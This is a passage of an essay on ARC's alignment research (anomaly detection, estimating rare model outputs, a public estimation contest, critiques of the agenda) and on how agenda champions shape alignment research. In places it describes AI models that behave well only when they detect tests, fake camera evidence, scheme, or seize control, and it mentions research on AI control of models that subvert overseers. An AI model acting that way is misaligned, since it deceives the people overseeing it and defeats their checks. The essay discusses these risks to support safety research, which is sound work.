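ARC moved towards mathematics instead. If people had an explanation of why the camera shows a diamond during training, they could notice when it shows one for some other reason. In training, the diamond appears on screen because it is in the vault. When a thief leaves a photograph in its place, that explanation no longer accounts for the picture, and the system can raise an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The approach is attractive because nobody has to find the AI's concept of a diamond or decide which reporter is honest.

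A computer would have to find and use these explanations by itself, so they need a mathematical form. Proof is too strict a standard because people can prove very little about a large network, so ARC looked to the informal arguments that mathematicians already trust.

Mathematicians are confident that there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), but nobody has proved it. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about one time in 191. They are not quite independent, because n + 2 is odd whenever n is, which raises the estimate to one in 95. One of the two is also more likely to be divisible by 3 than independence would suggest, which lowers it to one in 127. Similar corrections for every other prime bring the estimate to about one in 145. Chances of this size add up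 without limit as the numbers grow, so there should be infinitely many pairs.

Such an argument can be wrong, but anyone can improve it by pointing out a connection it missed. ARC wanted a formal language for arguments of this kind, which it called heuristic explanations. It also adopted the no-coincidence principle, a bold belief that Christiano credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The principle holds that whenever a computation does something a simple estimate would not predict, there is a reason, and that reason is not much more complicated to state than the surprising fact itself.

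ARC also wanted to use explanations to estimate the probability of very rare events. Suppose developers have a detector that recognises catastrophic actions. They would like to train a model until its chance of setting off the detector is negligible, but they can't measure such a small chance just by running the model. *Competing with sampling*, an ARC progress report from November 2025, gives a simple example. The detector goes off only if three independent conditions all hold, and each has a one-in-a-million chance, so the combined chance is one in 10¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three chances with about three million runs, whereas someone who only watches the detector needs about 10¹⁸.

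Some inputs are impossible to test. For example, a model might misbehave only when given the factors of RSA-2048, which testers can't supply because nobody knows them.

ARC's early experiments on estimating the probability of rare outputs were only moderately encouraging. Methods that modelled the network's internal activity beat naive sampling but lost to methods that searched for inputs leading to the rare output. The team then moved to simpler networks and a more precise goal, as Jacob Hilton of ARC described in the talk *Low probability estimation*.

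### Matching random sampling

The new goal is the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it is the conjecture that for any quantity people can estimate by running a network on random inputs, there is a method that estimates it at least as well, for the same amount of computing, by reasoning from the network's structure. Stated a little more exactly, for each type of network there should be an estimator G that takes three things: the network's weights, an explanation π no longer than roughly the weights themselves, and a tolerance ε. It has to meet three conditions:

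- It takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
- It is mechanistic.

An explanation could pass by just stating the answer, so ARC requires G to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a working rule: never assume that behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have. Suppose an estimator runs a network on a hundred inputs and gets the output 1 each time. Someone extrapolating from that sample, as a pollster does, would conclude that the output is nearly always 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects its estimate only for those hundred inputs,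 unless the explanation gives a reason to expect the same output elsewhere. The rule is counterintuitive, but it matters for a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, because its behaviour in tests may not show how it behaves otherwise.

*Competing with sampling* also gives a small example, a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough analysis suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Random sampling needs about 10,000 inputs to detect the difference. Suppose the explanation π shows that only the first ten bits affect the output. The estimator can then try all 1,024 settings of those bits and find that, say, 502 give a 1. The result is exact and takes about a tenth as many inputs as sampling.

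With only 512 runs, the mechanistic method tries half of the settings and treats the others as evenly split. When the outputs have no further pattern, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. That is a modest improvement, and ARC expects large ones only where a network has a lot of structure to exploit, as trained networks do.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which a program monitors the network's training and builds the explanation alongside it, in no more time than the training takes. Winer's reason for monitoring the training is that analysing the weights afterwards would be hopeless if someone had scrambled the network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does.

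### Random networks

During 2025, ARC found methods that match sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula comes out true. Its main result on networks followed in May 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimated the average output of plain layered networks with random weights without running any inputs through them.

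A single neuron shows why this is possible. Suppose it multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs follow independent standard bell curves, the sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². A textbook formula gives the neuron's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average to within 1% by sampling would typically take about 21,000 runs.

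The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow bell curves. Wu and colleagues describe each layer's activity by its cumulants, which are statistics that start with averages and covariances and then measure finer departures from a bell curve. They calculate each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but gives a more accurate answer.

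On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this beat sampling across a wide range of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, which ARC needs because the catastrophes it is concerned with are rare. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for networks of fixed depth with a somewhat simplified type of neuron, their best method needs fewer operations than sampling to reach high accuracy, by a factor equal to the network's width.

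The method is weaker on deeper networks. They conjecture that its squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant they track. With K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width makes this limit 512 times larger.

### A contest that sampling nearly won

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* then invited the public to do better, offering at least $100,000 in prizes for estimating the average output of random networks. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC expected the best methods to avoid sampling entirely.

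ARC's approach did badly in the first main round, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, found that improved forms of sampling performed best among them. The gain from tracking third-order cumulants shrank from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, and the calculation became unstable. The survey could not cover the very best entries because they were unpublished, but the organisers saw the same pattern. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced that the next networks would be wider and shallower, to make cumulant methods more competitive.

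This looks like changing the test to suit the method, though the organisers were open about it. The new networks had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, a depth-to-width ratio of 1 to 64. That matches the successful experiment with four layers of 256, whereas the ratio in the first round was 1 to 8. If the conjecture about depth is right, ARC's method should have performed well again, and it did. In September, *Everything we tried*, by a contestant ranked about tenth, reported that a cumulant method beat sampling by a factor of about 200. So the theory seems to predict quite well where the method works, but real AI systems may not have the proportions it needs.

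The contest also let people contribute without understanding or believing in ARC's plan for aligning AI. Claude wrote all the code for 504aldo, a one-person team, and other contestants soon copied and improved it. Winer likewise thinks ARC can parcel out problems of this kind to academics in different fields.

### Trained networks and what remains of ELK

A random network has not learned anything, so it has no hidden knowledge to elicit. Christiano's second and riskier bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, and results on random networks provide little evidence about that.

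ARC's test bed for trained networks is AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models trained on simple tasks. One has 432 parameters and correctly identifies the second largest of ten numbers about 95% of the time. ARC would like a method that calculates this accuracy from the weights. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that doing so for AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. Another participant reported calculating the 432-parameter model's accuracy exactly, using software that remains private. However, ARC needs a general method that requires computation growing no faster than that of training, and analyzing each small model separately would not provide one.

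How much of the original problem would remain if all this succeeded? Christiano answered a version of this question about chess. An explanation of a chess program would never contain the statement that the program is not trying. But the explanation has to capture whatever makes the program lose, so an estimate of its chance of winning a particular game would fall if it was not trying in that game. Similarly, an operator could ask for the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident, and that estimate should jump when a model starts to seize control.

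That works only if an investigation would uncover the truth. If the model could fool the investigators too, the operator again faces the problem of the photograph in front of the camera. Christiano concedes this, and says ARC will eventually have to return to the question of how to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just to the observations. Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to do this. Winer writes that he can't begin to articulate how it would work, and that he doesn't get the sense anyone else at ARC can either. ARC has made it a low priority. The agenda has kept ELK's purpose and made its mathematics far more definite, partly by setting aside the step needed to tell whether a convincing report is honest.

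### Fifteen months at ARC

David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theorist from October 2023 to January 2025. Soon after he joined, he noticed that nobody had written down many of the team's central questions, and he volunteered to explain them to the public. Each time he tried, he could not present the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who had the fullest picture of it. He kept waiting to understand their views better, and wrote his account only after leaving, when he had concluded that he never would.

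Matolcsi took much of the blame for how little ARC had said in public, and he warned that he had probably misrepresented some of what Christiano and Xu believe. His difficulty may have been particular to him, but he was a full-time researcher trying to understand the agenda, with constant access to his colleagues. Winer's admission about anomaly detection also suggests that parts of the plan were hard to pass on because they were not yet definite. A champion with a strong intuition can work with a plan like that for years, but it gives little guidance to colleagues who don't share the intuition.

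Outsiders had similar trouble. One critic compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple computer programs, and complained that ARC had built a huge agenda on a single idea without defending it. Hilton called this probably the best critique he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and agreed that the team had focused too much on one narrow version of them. He thought ARC had to balance persuading sceptics with acting on its own convictions.

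The Alignment Research Center supported Matolcsi in writing his largely negative posts and drew attention to them on its website.

### Matolcsi's objections and two rounds of replies

He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text. The full explanation involves American history, which is not in the network, so ARC has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But if ARC accepts some brute facts, it is unclear what stops it from accepting "the model behaves nicely when we test it" as another. That fact needs an explanation, because a scheming model would also behave nicely in tests.

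ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line by giving the search for explanations a limited budget and rewarding it for explaining what mattered most. Matolcsi thought this moved the problem without solving it. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon circles the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach any plans the model had to deceive people. To avoid this, the search would have to explain only what the model itself understands, and he doubted that this idea made sense.

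He had a related worry about explanations that refer to goals. People expect food on supermarket shelves because competent staff are trying to put it there, and there is hardly any other short explanation. But "a competent AI is trying to make the cameras show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI protected the diamond or faked the video.

An ARC researcher replied at the time, in a personal capacity, that the best case for the work rested on a more modest goal. A formal framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, the researcher argued, would surely be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this goal could not avoid the problem of brute facts. After discussing it with others, the researcher decided that Matolcsi was basically right about any realistic use in alignment.

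Christiano's 2026 replies are much bolder. He said that ARC no longer treats any fact about a pure computation as brute, meaning accepted without explanation. If a chess program is 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC should be able to derive that figure from the program and its opponent, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. ARC allows brute facts only about data from the outside world, and prefers the simplest ones that are sufficient. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not settle on it.

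He also thinks the budget is no longer a problem. A model with a trillion parameters should have a single explanation of about the same size, covering all the structure it has learned. The explanation leaves out unimportant details because the estimator handles them with its own computing time. He largely agreed with Matolcsi about AIs that build or direct other AIs. ARC hopes to align present kinds of systems but can't promise that they will align their successors.

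These answers are clearer than anything ARC could offer in 2025. They also mean that if ARC fails to explain a network that does pure computation, it can't say afterwards that the behaviour was a brute fact. But Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi had asked how ARC would decide what to explain. ARC now answers that it will explain everything the network has learned, which it has not yet managed for a trained network of any size. Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly.

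### ARC with and without Christiano

Christiano led ARC until April 2024, when he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Under him, ARC posed ELK, ran the prize contest and began searching for heuristic explanations. It had many ideas but no agreed way to tell whether it was making progress. Matolcsi compared the team to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with some laying bricks in Liverpool while others planned the road in New York.

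Under Hilton, ARC became easier to follow. He published a map of how its projects fitted together, and the team spent more time on small networks and measurable tasks. In 2025, ARC adopted the matching sampling principle, which gave it a benchmark for the first time, because anyone can check whether a method beats sampling. *Competing with sampling* described that year's conceptual and theoretical progress as the fastest since its author first came to ARC as an intern in 2022.

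Few people besides Christiano fully understood the agenda, yet it seems to have advanced fastest while he was away. That judgement comes from inside ARC, though, and the team may have needed several years of confused work before the right question appeared. The cumulant method also dates from a 2022 paper that Christiano co-wrote, and he was involved again by May 2026, when he was a joint senior author of the paper on random networks. Still, his colleagues replaced the vaguest part of his plan with a question that other people could work on, which he had not managed in the years when he was in charge.

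Since returning as executive director in 2026, Christiano has continued to pursue the new question and made stronger claims about it. Hilton remains vice president of research. The post announcing Christiano's return also advertised for someone to automate as much of ARC's technical work as possible, which is easier now that an AI can try to improve a score. Christiano still works for the government one day a week.

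### A 10% chance and an early test

Christiano gives a 10% chance of reaching his ambitious goals, which are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to make that work for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. They depend on both of his bets, that good explanations exist and that they are practical to find. If, for illustration, these bets had a 90% and a 40% chance of being right, both would be right 36% of the time. The drop from 36% to 10% would then come mostly from the risk of not finishing the work.

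Matolcsi accepted that a plan with a low chance of success can deserve full commitment if success would be valuable enough. He reported that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance, and he agreed that this would clearly make it worth pursuing, but he put the chance at roughly zero. He admitted that this might sound overconfident, but said that if he allowed even a small probability out of modesty, he would have to go back to ARC because the stakes were so high.

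The argument depends on whether the chance of success is 10% or, say, 0.1%, which would make the work a hundred times less valuable. The people who understand the plan best are the ones who believe in it, and Matolcsi's experience suggests that others can't easily check their estimate. This makes it more important that a failure might well show within 6 to 12 months, as Christiano expects.

A long shot takes less time on average if the team can find out early that it will fail. Suppose a four-year project has a 10% chance of success, and if it is going to fail, the team has a 60% chance of finding that out after one year. If the team stops when that happens, it will spend 2.4 years on average instead of four, with the same chance of success. If the project survives the first year, its chance of success rises to about 22%, which gives outsiders who never understood the plan a reason to take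 it more seriously.

The two sides even agree on what would be impressive. Matolcsi wrote that he would be extremely impressed, and surprised, if ARC found one method that could explain several small networks trained on different tasks. Winer thinks good toy examples would be a huge win for ARC and that continued failure to produce them would be "a huge red flag". Christiano says he is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

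Failing to find a method in a year does not show that none exists. Christiano has not tied his 6 to 12 months to a particular network or task, and a champion who makes partial progress on AlgZoo could reasonably ask for another year. The test would be much stronger if ARC named in advance the networks it expected to explain by a given date.

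## How a champion's confidence affects other researchers and funders

David Matolcsi spent fifteen months at ARC and still could not check its leaders' estimate of success. Most researchers and funders know much less about the agendas they judge, so a confident champion can influence them a lot. The champion says which results count as progress, teaches newcomers, attracts money from people who trust the champion, and offers an estimate of success that colleagues may adopt. Any of these can help or mislead the field, and there is little evidence about how often each happens.

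### Deciding what counts as progress

A new agenda has no agreed measure of success, so somebody has to propose one. If the champion proposes a good one, outsiders can contribute without sharing the champion's hopes for the agenda. ARC's contest worked this way because anyone could check whether a method beat random sampling.

An agenda can do well by its own standard and still be failing, as sparse autoencoders did while their reconstruction scores improved. Daniel Tan worked on them in 2024 and gave up at the end of that year. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, he complained that researchers in the area often focused on proving a method valid instead of answering the question it was meant for. They could not agree on what a feature was.

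Naming an area also affects what people notice. Tan proposed the term "prosaic interpretability" for work that uses experiments to build up a picture of how models think, without starting from a theory of neural networks. One commenter replied that a name helps newcomers find an area but, like a streetlight, makes some things easier to see and others harder. Another pointed out that the papers Tan admired barely looked inside models. If his term had caught on, people might have argued about whether a project counted as interpretability when they should have asked whether it was useful.

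### Training newcomers

Most alignment researchers are new to the field, so what beginners learn soon becomes common knowledge in it. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that, of about 125 alignment researchers surveyed in spring 2024, only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, and most were under 30.

A champion can save other researchers years by giving them working tools and a list of problems, but they may then learn to see every problem as one for those tools. Tan's account shows both effects. He read about a way to trace how autoencoder features affect one another and became "incredibly convinced" that something like it would explain language models from end to end. He joined what he called the "SAE bandwagon", built a tool at a hackathon, and went through Neel Nanda's training phase at MATS. He then looked for the circuits that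 make a small Google model refuse requests and found almost nothing of interest.

After about six months, Tan concluded that the insides of models were far messier than the theories implied. He thought he had learned to work fast and not to fool himself, but had learned very little about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models. He also described a "bubble" in which researchers drifted towards problems that mattered only to each other. His remedy was to talk to people who did not work on interpretability.

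This is one person's experience, and Tan blamed his own motivation and research taste as well as the field. Nanda had not promised his students success, so Tan seems to have become too optimistic mostly on his own. Tan then returned to MATS to work under Owain Evans, whose papers had impressed him, so he moved from one established researcher's programme to another's.

It is hard to say how many people have worked on each agenda. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese counted about 600 full-time technical safety researchers. The organisations he classed under interpretability have about 122 people in total, compared with eight in the agent foundations groups that are still active and four at ARC, and he had no category for debate.

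These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he called an "intuitive guess" for each organisation. Because he gave each one a single category, all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability and none of Google DeepMind's 30 do, even though they include Nanda's interpretability team. One reader noticed that he kept revising past years' figures upwards, and suggested that the true current total might be one and a half to two times his estimate. MATS is listed as 20 people doing miscellaneous research, so the figures don't show how many fellowship places go to each topic.

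Shallow Review counts by agenda instead, but it is based on only about two hours of work per entry and uses only public information. It estimates that 10 to 100 people work on monitoring models' written reasoning and 5 to 50 on AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. The categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice, and one of them, *Other interpretability*, covers work as different as methods borrowed from physics and the philosopher David Chalmers's proposals. The data are good enough to show that interpretability is many times larger than agent foundations, but not whether an agenda grew by a fifth last year.

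### Funding people one trusts

A funder who waits for clear results will never pay for research that needs ten years to produce them. Backing someone with good judgement is a reasonable alternative and sometimes works well. For example, Redwood Research developed AI control with money from Open Philanthropy and two other philanthropic funders. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind and staff of the UK AI Security Institute have since endorsed the approach.

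Researchers and funders can easily mistake trust in a person for evidence about an agenda. Open Philanthropy made its larger grant to MIRI mainly because of one enthusiastic reviewer. O'Brien and colleagues warn that without better guidance, funders and newcomers may follow the most visible labs and the prevailing ideas, and crowd out less publicised work that would do more good.

The people funders meet are also an unusual group. AE Studio asked its survey respondents whether they saw themselves as optimists in general, not just about alignment, and found a cluster of extremely optimistic people among those who led alignment organisations. The company took this as a sign of what motivates good leaders. That may be right, but pessimists probably also start fewer organisations, so a funder who talks mainly to founders will hear from few pessimists.

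Figures for funding are even poorer than those for people. Shallow Review names the funders of many agendas but seldom the amounts. One exception is the more than $1 million that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put into research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general. Coefficient Giving also funds work on topics as different as removing dangerous knowledge from models and studying their values, and it paid for Shallow Review as well, so it matters a great deal whom its staff trust. For research inside the companies, Shallow Review often lists little more than that most of the industry funds it.

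Surveys should let funders compare a champion's view with those of other researchers. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate research areas, and 53 did. Eight of them rated eliciting latent knowledge on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave it an average of 4.25 for importance, meaning that solving it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. Its average for tractability, meaning that $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress, was 3.25, where 3 is neutral.

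This isn't really an outside verdict on Paul Christiano's agenda. The survey asked people to rate only areas they knew well, and O'Brien and colleagues had recruited many respondents because of key papers they had written in those areas. Since the answers were anonymous, nobody could check whether people had favoured their own work. The two-year limit also puts slow agendas at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

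### Deferring to a champion's judgement

Suppose ten researchers assess an agenda. Its champion gives it a 60% chance of success, and the other nine independently say 10%, so the average is (60 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 15%. If six of the nine then adopt the champion's figure out of respect, the average rises to (7 × 60 + 3 × 10) / 10 = 45% without any new evidence. A funder who polls the group now will find seven of the ten in favour and can't tell that all seven answers reflect one person's opinion.

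It is sensible for colleagues to defer somewhat to the champion, who has usually thought about the agenda for longest. Suppose a colleague believes there is a probability q that the champion has noticed something real that the others missed, in which case 60% is the right figure, and that otherwise 10% is right. The colleague's estimate, in percent, should then be 60q + 10(1 − q), which is 15% if q is 0.1 and 35% if q is 0.5. Only someone certain that the champion was right should go all the way to 60%.

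Other researchers and funders also have a reason to discount the champion's figure. The person who takes up an unpopular agenda is likely to be whoever thought most highly of it, and that person's estimate is probably too high. If the right figure is 20% and ten careful, unbiased people miss it by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest of their estimates will be about 35% on average. Someone who listens only to the most hopeful of the ten will therefore tend to overestimate the figure.

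Researchers can get the benefits of deference with fewer of its drawbacks if they write down their own estimate before hearing the champion's, then report both that estimate and their later one. In the example, a funder would then see nine separate judgements of 10% and know that six people had later changed their minds.

AE Studio came closest to testing whether alignment researchers defer this much. Its survey asked people to rate all the main research directions, including those they did not work on, and to predict how the whole field would rate them. Respondents were most hopeful about evaluations and interpretability, and least hopeful about theory. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews, found similar enthusiasm for interpretability and evaluations. AE Studio's respondents predicted the field's ratings accurately, so they knew which directions were popular. This could be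 because they copied each other, or because they had all read the same papers and drawn the same conclusions.

Other answers suggest that respondents did not simply copy their colleagues. Most respondents in 2024 did not expect human-level AI within five years but believed that most of their colleagues did. Someone who adopted what they took to be the general view would have given the same answer to both questions. Tan also went against the general view when he gave up on mechanistic interpretability just as public optimism about it was rising. He said that this left him feeling very conflicted.

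In a companion survey, about 250 effective altruists, whose movement overlaps with the alignment field, rated work on AI and other existential risks at 3.84 out of 5 on average, but predicted that their community would rate it at 4.43. AE Studio noticed that actual funding was closer to the predictions than to the real opinions, and suggested that people had inferred the community's views from the priorities of large funders. If alignment researchers do the same, a grant to a champion could persuade them that their colleagues approve of the agenda, even if those colleagues have never looked at it.

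In written comments, AE Studio's alignment respondents described the field as small, insular and "overly influenced by a few thought leaders". They also worried that it had few ways to correct its mistakes and no objective measure of a project's impact. However, the company summarised these comments with a language model and did not report how many people made each one. It recruited nearly all its respondents through posts on two internet forums. It also favours neglected approaches itself, which gave it some interest in finding the field too narrow.

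### What happens to a field when its leading scientist dies

Nobody can rerun alignment research without its champions, but economists have used early deaths to approximate that experiment in biology. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while they were still doing research.

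The economists took each paper that a star scientist had led in the last five years of life and used an algorithm to collect the papers most similar to it, treating each collection as a small subfield. The algorithm compared keywords, titles and abstracts and ignored who had cited or worked with whom. The economists then compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose stars were still alive. They chose the comparison subfields by matching the original papers on journal, year, citations and number of authors, and the stars on age. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, so a later difference was probably due to the loss of the star.

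After a star researcher died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the subfield's papers before the death, so in a subfield with 100 papers a year, this means roughly two fewer from them and eight more from others. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals.

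The outsiders' work was often good, at least as judged by citations. The number of their papers in the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. The new papers addressed the subfield's central questions but drew more on recent ideas and on work from elsewhere.

The stars do not seem to have kept people out deliberately. Only three of the 452 had sat on panels that reviewed government grant applications in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. In support of this, outsiders' output rose by about 13% where the star had been among the more highly cited, and by only about 4%, which could be chance, where the star had not. Fewer outsiders also seem to have entered the field where the star's close collaborators still had influence over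 grants and journals.

These findings do not settle whether fields are better off without their leading figures. Azoulay and colleagues came close to saying they are in an earlier working paper, where they wrote that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long", but they were more careful in the published version. The outsiders did not publish more papers overall, so they must have given up other work to enter the subfield, and nobody knows what that work would have been worth. The alignment agendas are also all young by the standards of biology, and a dominant figure may be useful while a field is young, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's results.

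Applying the study to alignment has more basic problems. Its stars were scientists who had received many grants and honours from their fields, whereas a champion's colleagues mostly doubt the agenda. Chris Olah may be comparable to those stars by now, but Scott Garrabrant hardly is. Outsiders who stayed away from agent foundations probably did so because they thought it would not work, not because they were afraid to compete with Garrabrant. Azoulay and colleagues also advise against extending their results to fields organised differently from biology, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small.

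The study also works because deaths are usually unrelated to how promising a subfield is, whereas champions of alignment agendas tend to leave for reasons related to the agenda's promise. Beth Barnes and Christiano moved on from debate after finding a serious flaw in it, so if work on debate had then stopped, their absence and the flaw would both have been plausible causes. There are also only four agendas here, compared with 3,076 subfields in the study. I conclude from the study only that a leader's presence can help close colleagues while putting off outsiders, even if the leader doesn't mean to.

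### Why an agenda might last without a champion

Conviction is only one reason why people keep working on something. An agenda that regularly produces publishable results will attract researchers whether or not anybody believes in its ultimate goal. AE Studio suspected that this was why its respondents preferred evaluations and interpretability, where they could make measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. The company offered no direct evidence for this. Still, emergent misalignment grew very quickly without anyone having to defend it for years. Shallow Review calls it a new agenda and lists 17 pieces of work on it in its 2025 edition. (That catalogue mostly captures work that people can already write papers about, so it would miss a slow agenda's progress more easily.)

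Quick experiments make people more willing to try an idea, much as a champion's confidence does, because they can soon drop it if it fails. But a newcomer to agent foundations may need years to find out whether a theorem was worth proving.

Companies also have commercial reasons to support this research. Goodfire, founded in 2024, already had about 29 researchers in McAleese's count, more than any other organisation he listed under interpretability except Anthropic. Its investors don't need to believe anyone will ever understand a whole network, as long as customers will pay for a partial understanding. The clearest case is the work AI companies do after a model's initial training to make it behave as they want, which needs no champion because a company can't sell a model that ignores its users. Shallow Review estimates that more than 500 people do this work.

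Some people may stay in an area mainly because it is hard to leave. Tan had spent only six months on mechanistic interpretability when he noticed how few of his new skills would transfer. Someone with six years in it would have more to lose, and could easily mistake reluctance to start again for confidence in the agenda.

These explanations account for interpretability much better than for the other three agendas. Its researchers had results to publish, cheap experiments and several companies willing to employ them. When Nanda's team gave up on full reverse engineering, many others carried on, so the agenda evidently did not depend on that team's belief in it. Debate had less of this support, though Geoffrey Irving always had an employer who let him work on it. Agent foundations had almost none, and when MIRI let its team go, no company had a commercial reason to hire them. McAleese counted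 eight people in the remaining groups, excluding independent researchers such as Abram Demski.

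## Did the field explore better because of its champions?

Some of these agendas would probably have ended years earlier without their champions. The field did not necessarily gain from keeping them, because the people pursuing them could have worked on something else.

The best-known argument that a field can gain from champions comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined that just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence favoured the phlogiston theory of burning by 51% to 49%, and that at noon Antoine Lavoisier did an experiment that reversed the figures. If every chemist had followed the evidence, they would all have worked on phlogiston in the morning and switched to Lavoisier's theory as soon as they heard the news. Kitcher called this a badly run community, because when the evidence is so close, somebody should be developing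 each theory, even if some chemists have to work on the one they consider worse.

### Thirty researchers and two agendas

An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Thirty researchers choose between agenda A, which looks better, and agenda B. With n people, A succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − e^(−n/10)) and B independently succeeds with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−n/10)). Kitcher used similar formulas. The first person to join an agenda adds the most, and each later one adds less as the chance of success approaches its ceiling of 50% for A and 20% for B.

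If all thirty work on A, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds is about 0.475. If ten move to B, A's chance falls to 0.432 and B's rises from zero to 0.126. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − (1 − 0.432)(1 − 0.126), or about 0.504. If twenty move to B, it falls to 0.434.

The field does best with eight people working on B. If a champion recruits more than that, the benefit shrinks, and with seventeen or more, the field would do better if nobody worked on B.

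Ordinary ambition can produce some of the exploration that a champion would. Kitcher imagined researchers who care only about winning a prize, which is equally likely to go to anyone using the successful method. If all thirty work on A, each has about a 1.6% chance of the prize, but the first to switch to B would have a 1.9% chance. Three people would switch before there was no more advantage in doing so, raising the field's chance of success to 49.4%. That achieves more than half of the possible gain, even if no one believes in B more than the others do.

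### The assumptions that matter most

The example assumes that A and B succeed or fail independently. If B could succeed only when A did, moving ten people to B would lower the field's chance of success to 0.432. If B could succeed only when A failed, the same move would raise it to 0.559. An unlikely agenda is therefore worth much more if it doesn't depend on the same things as the popular ones.

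In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano argues for ARC's approach on the grounds that it would probably still work where many other alignment methods fail. He divides most alignment research into work on how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations, work on preventing harmful actions, and work on detecting misalignment, and he thinks many of these methods would fail together. For example, very capable models might learn to pursue whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details, and then adjusting those details would not improve the models' behaviour.

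The best way to divide researchers also depends on the odds. If B's ceiling were 2% instead of 20%, nobody should work on it, and moving ten people there would lower the field's chance from 0.475 to 0.440. ARC's leaders and former ARC theorist David Matolcsi disagree by at least this much about the odds of ARC's ambitious plan. Kitcher's simple model assumes that everyone knows the odds. In the project *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon instead treat approaches as points on a landscape that scientists know nothing about until they explore it, which is more like alignment research.

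Kitcher also considered agendas that need a critical mass of people. Suppose each agenda reaches its ceiling with twenty people, but the first few achieve very little. By Kitcher's formula for this case, one person on B adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the field's chance of success, while ten people raise it from 0.50 to 0.55. Nobody has much reason to move alone, so Kitcher thought a field might benefit from laboratory heads who could take their staff with them. This favours champions who can recruit others, as MIRI's could, over those who persist alone. But if each agenda needed all thirty people to reach its ceiling, moving ten to B would lower the chance from 0.50 to 0.40.

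Finally, the example assumes a fixed number of researchers, which Kitcher admitted was unrealistic. If B's champion brought in ten people who would otherwise have worked outside the field, A would lose nobody and the chance would rise to 0.541. Some of the complexity theorists whom Geoffrey Irving drew into debate may be such newcomers. Neel Nanda's students mostly wanted to work on AI safety already, so recruiting them to interpretability probably drew more people away from other agendas.

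### Does anyone have to be overconfident?

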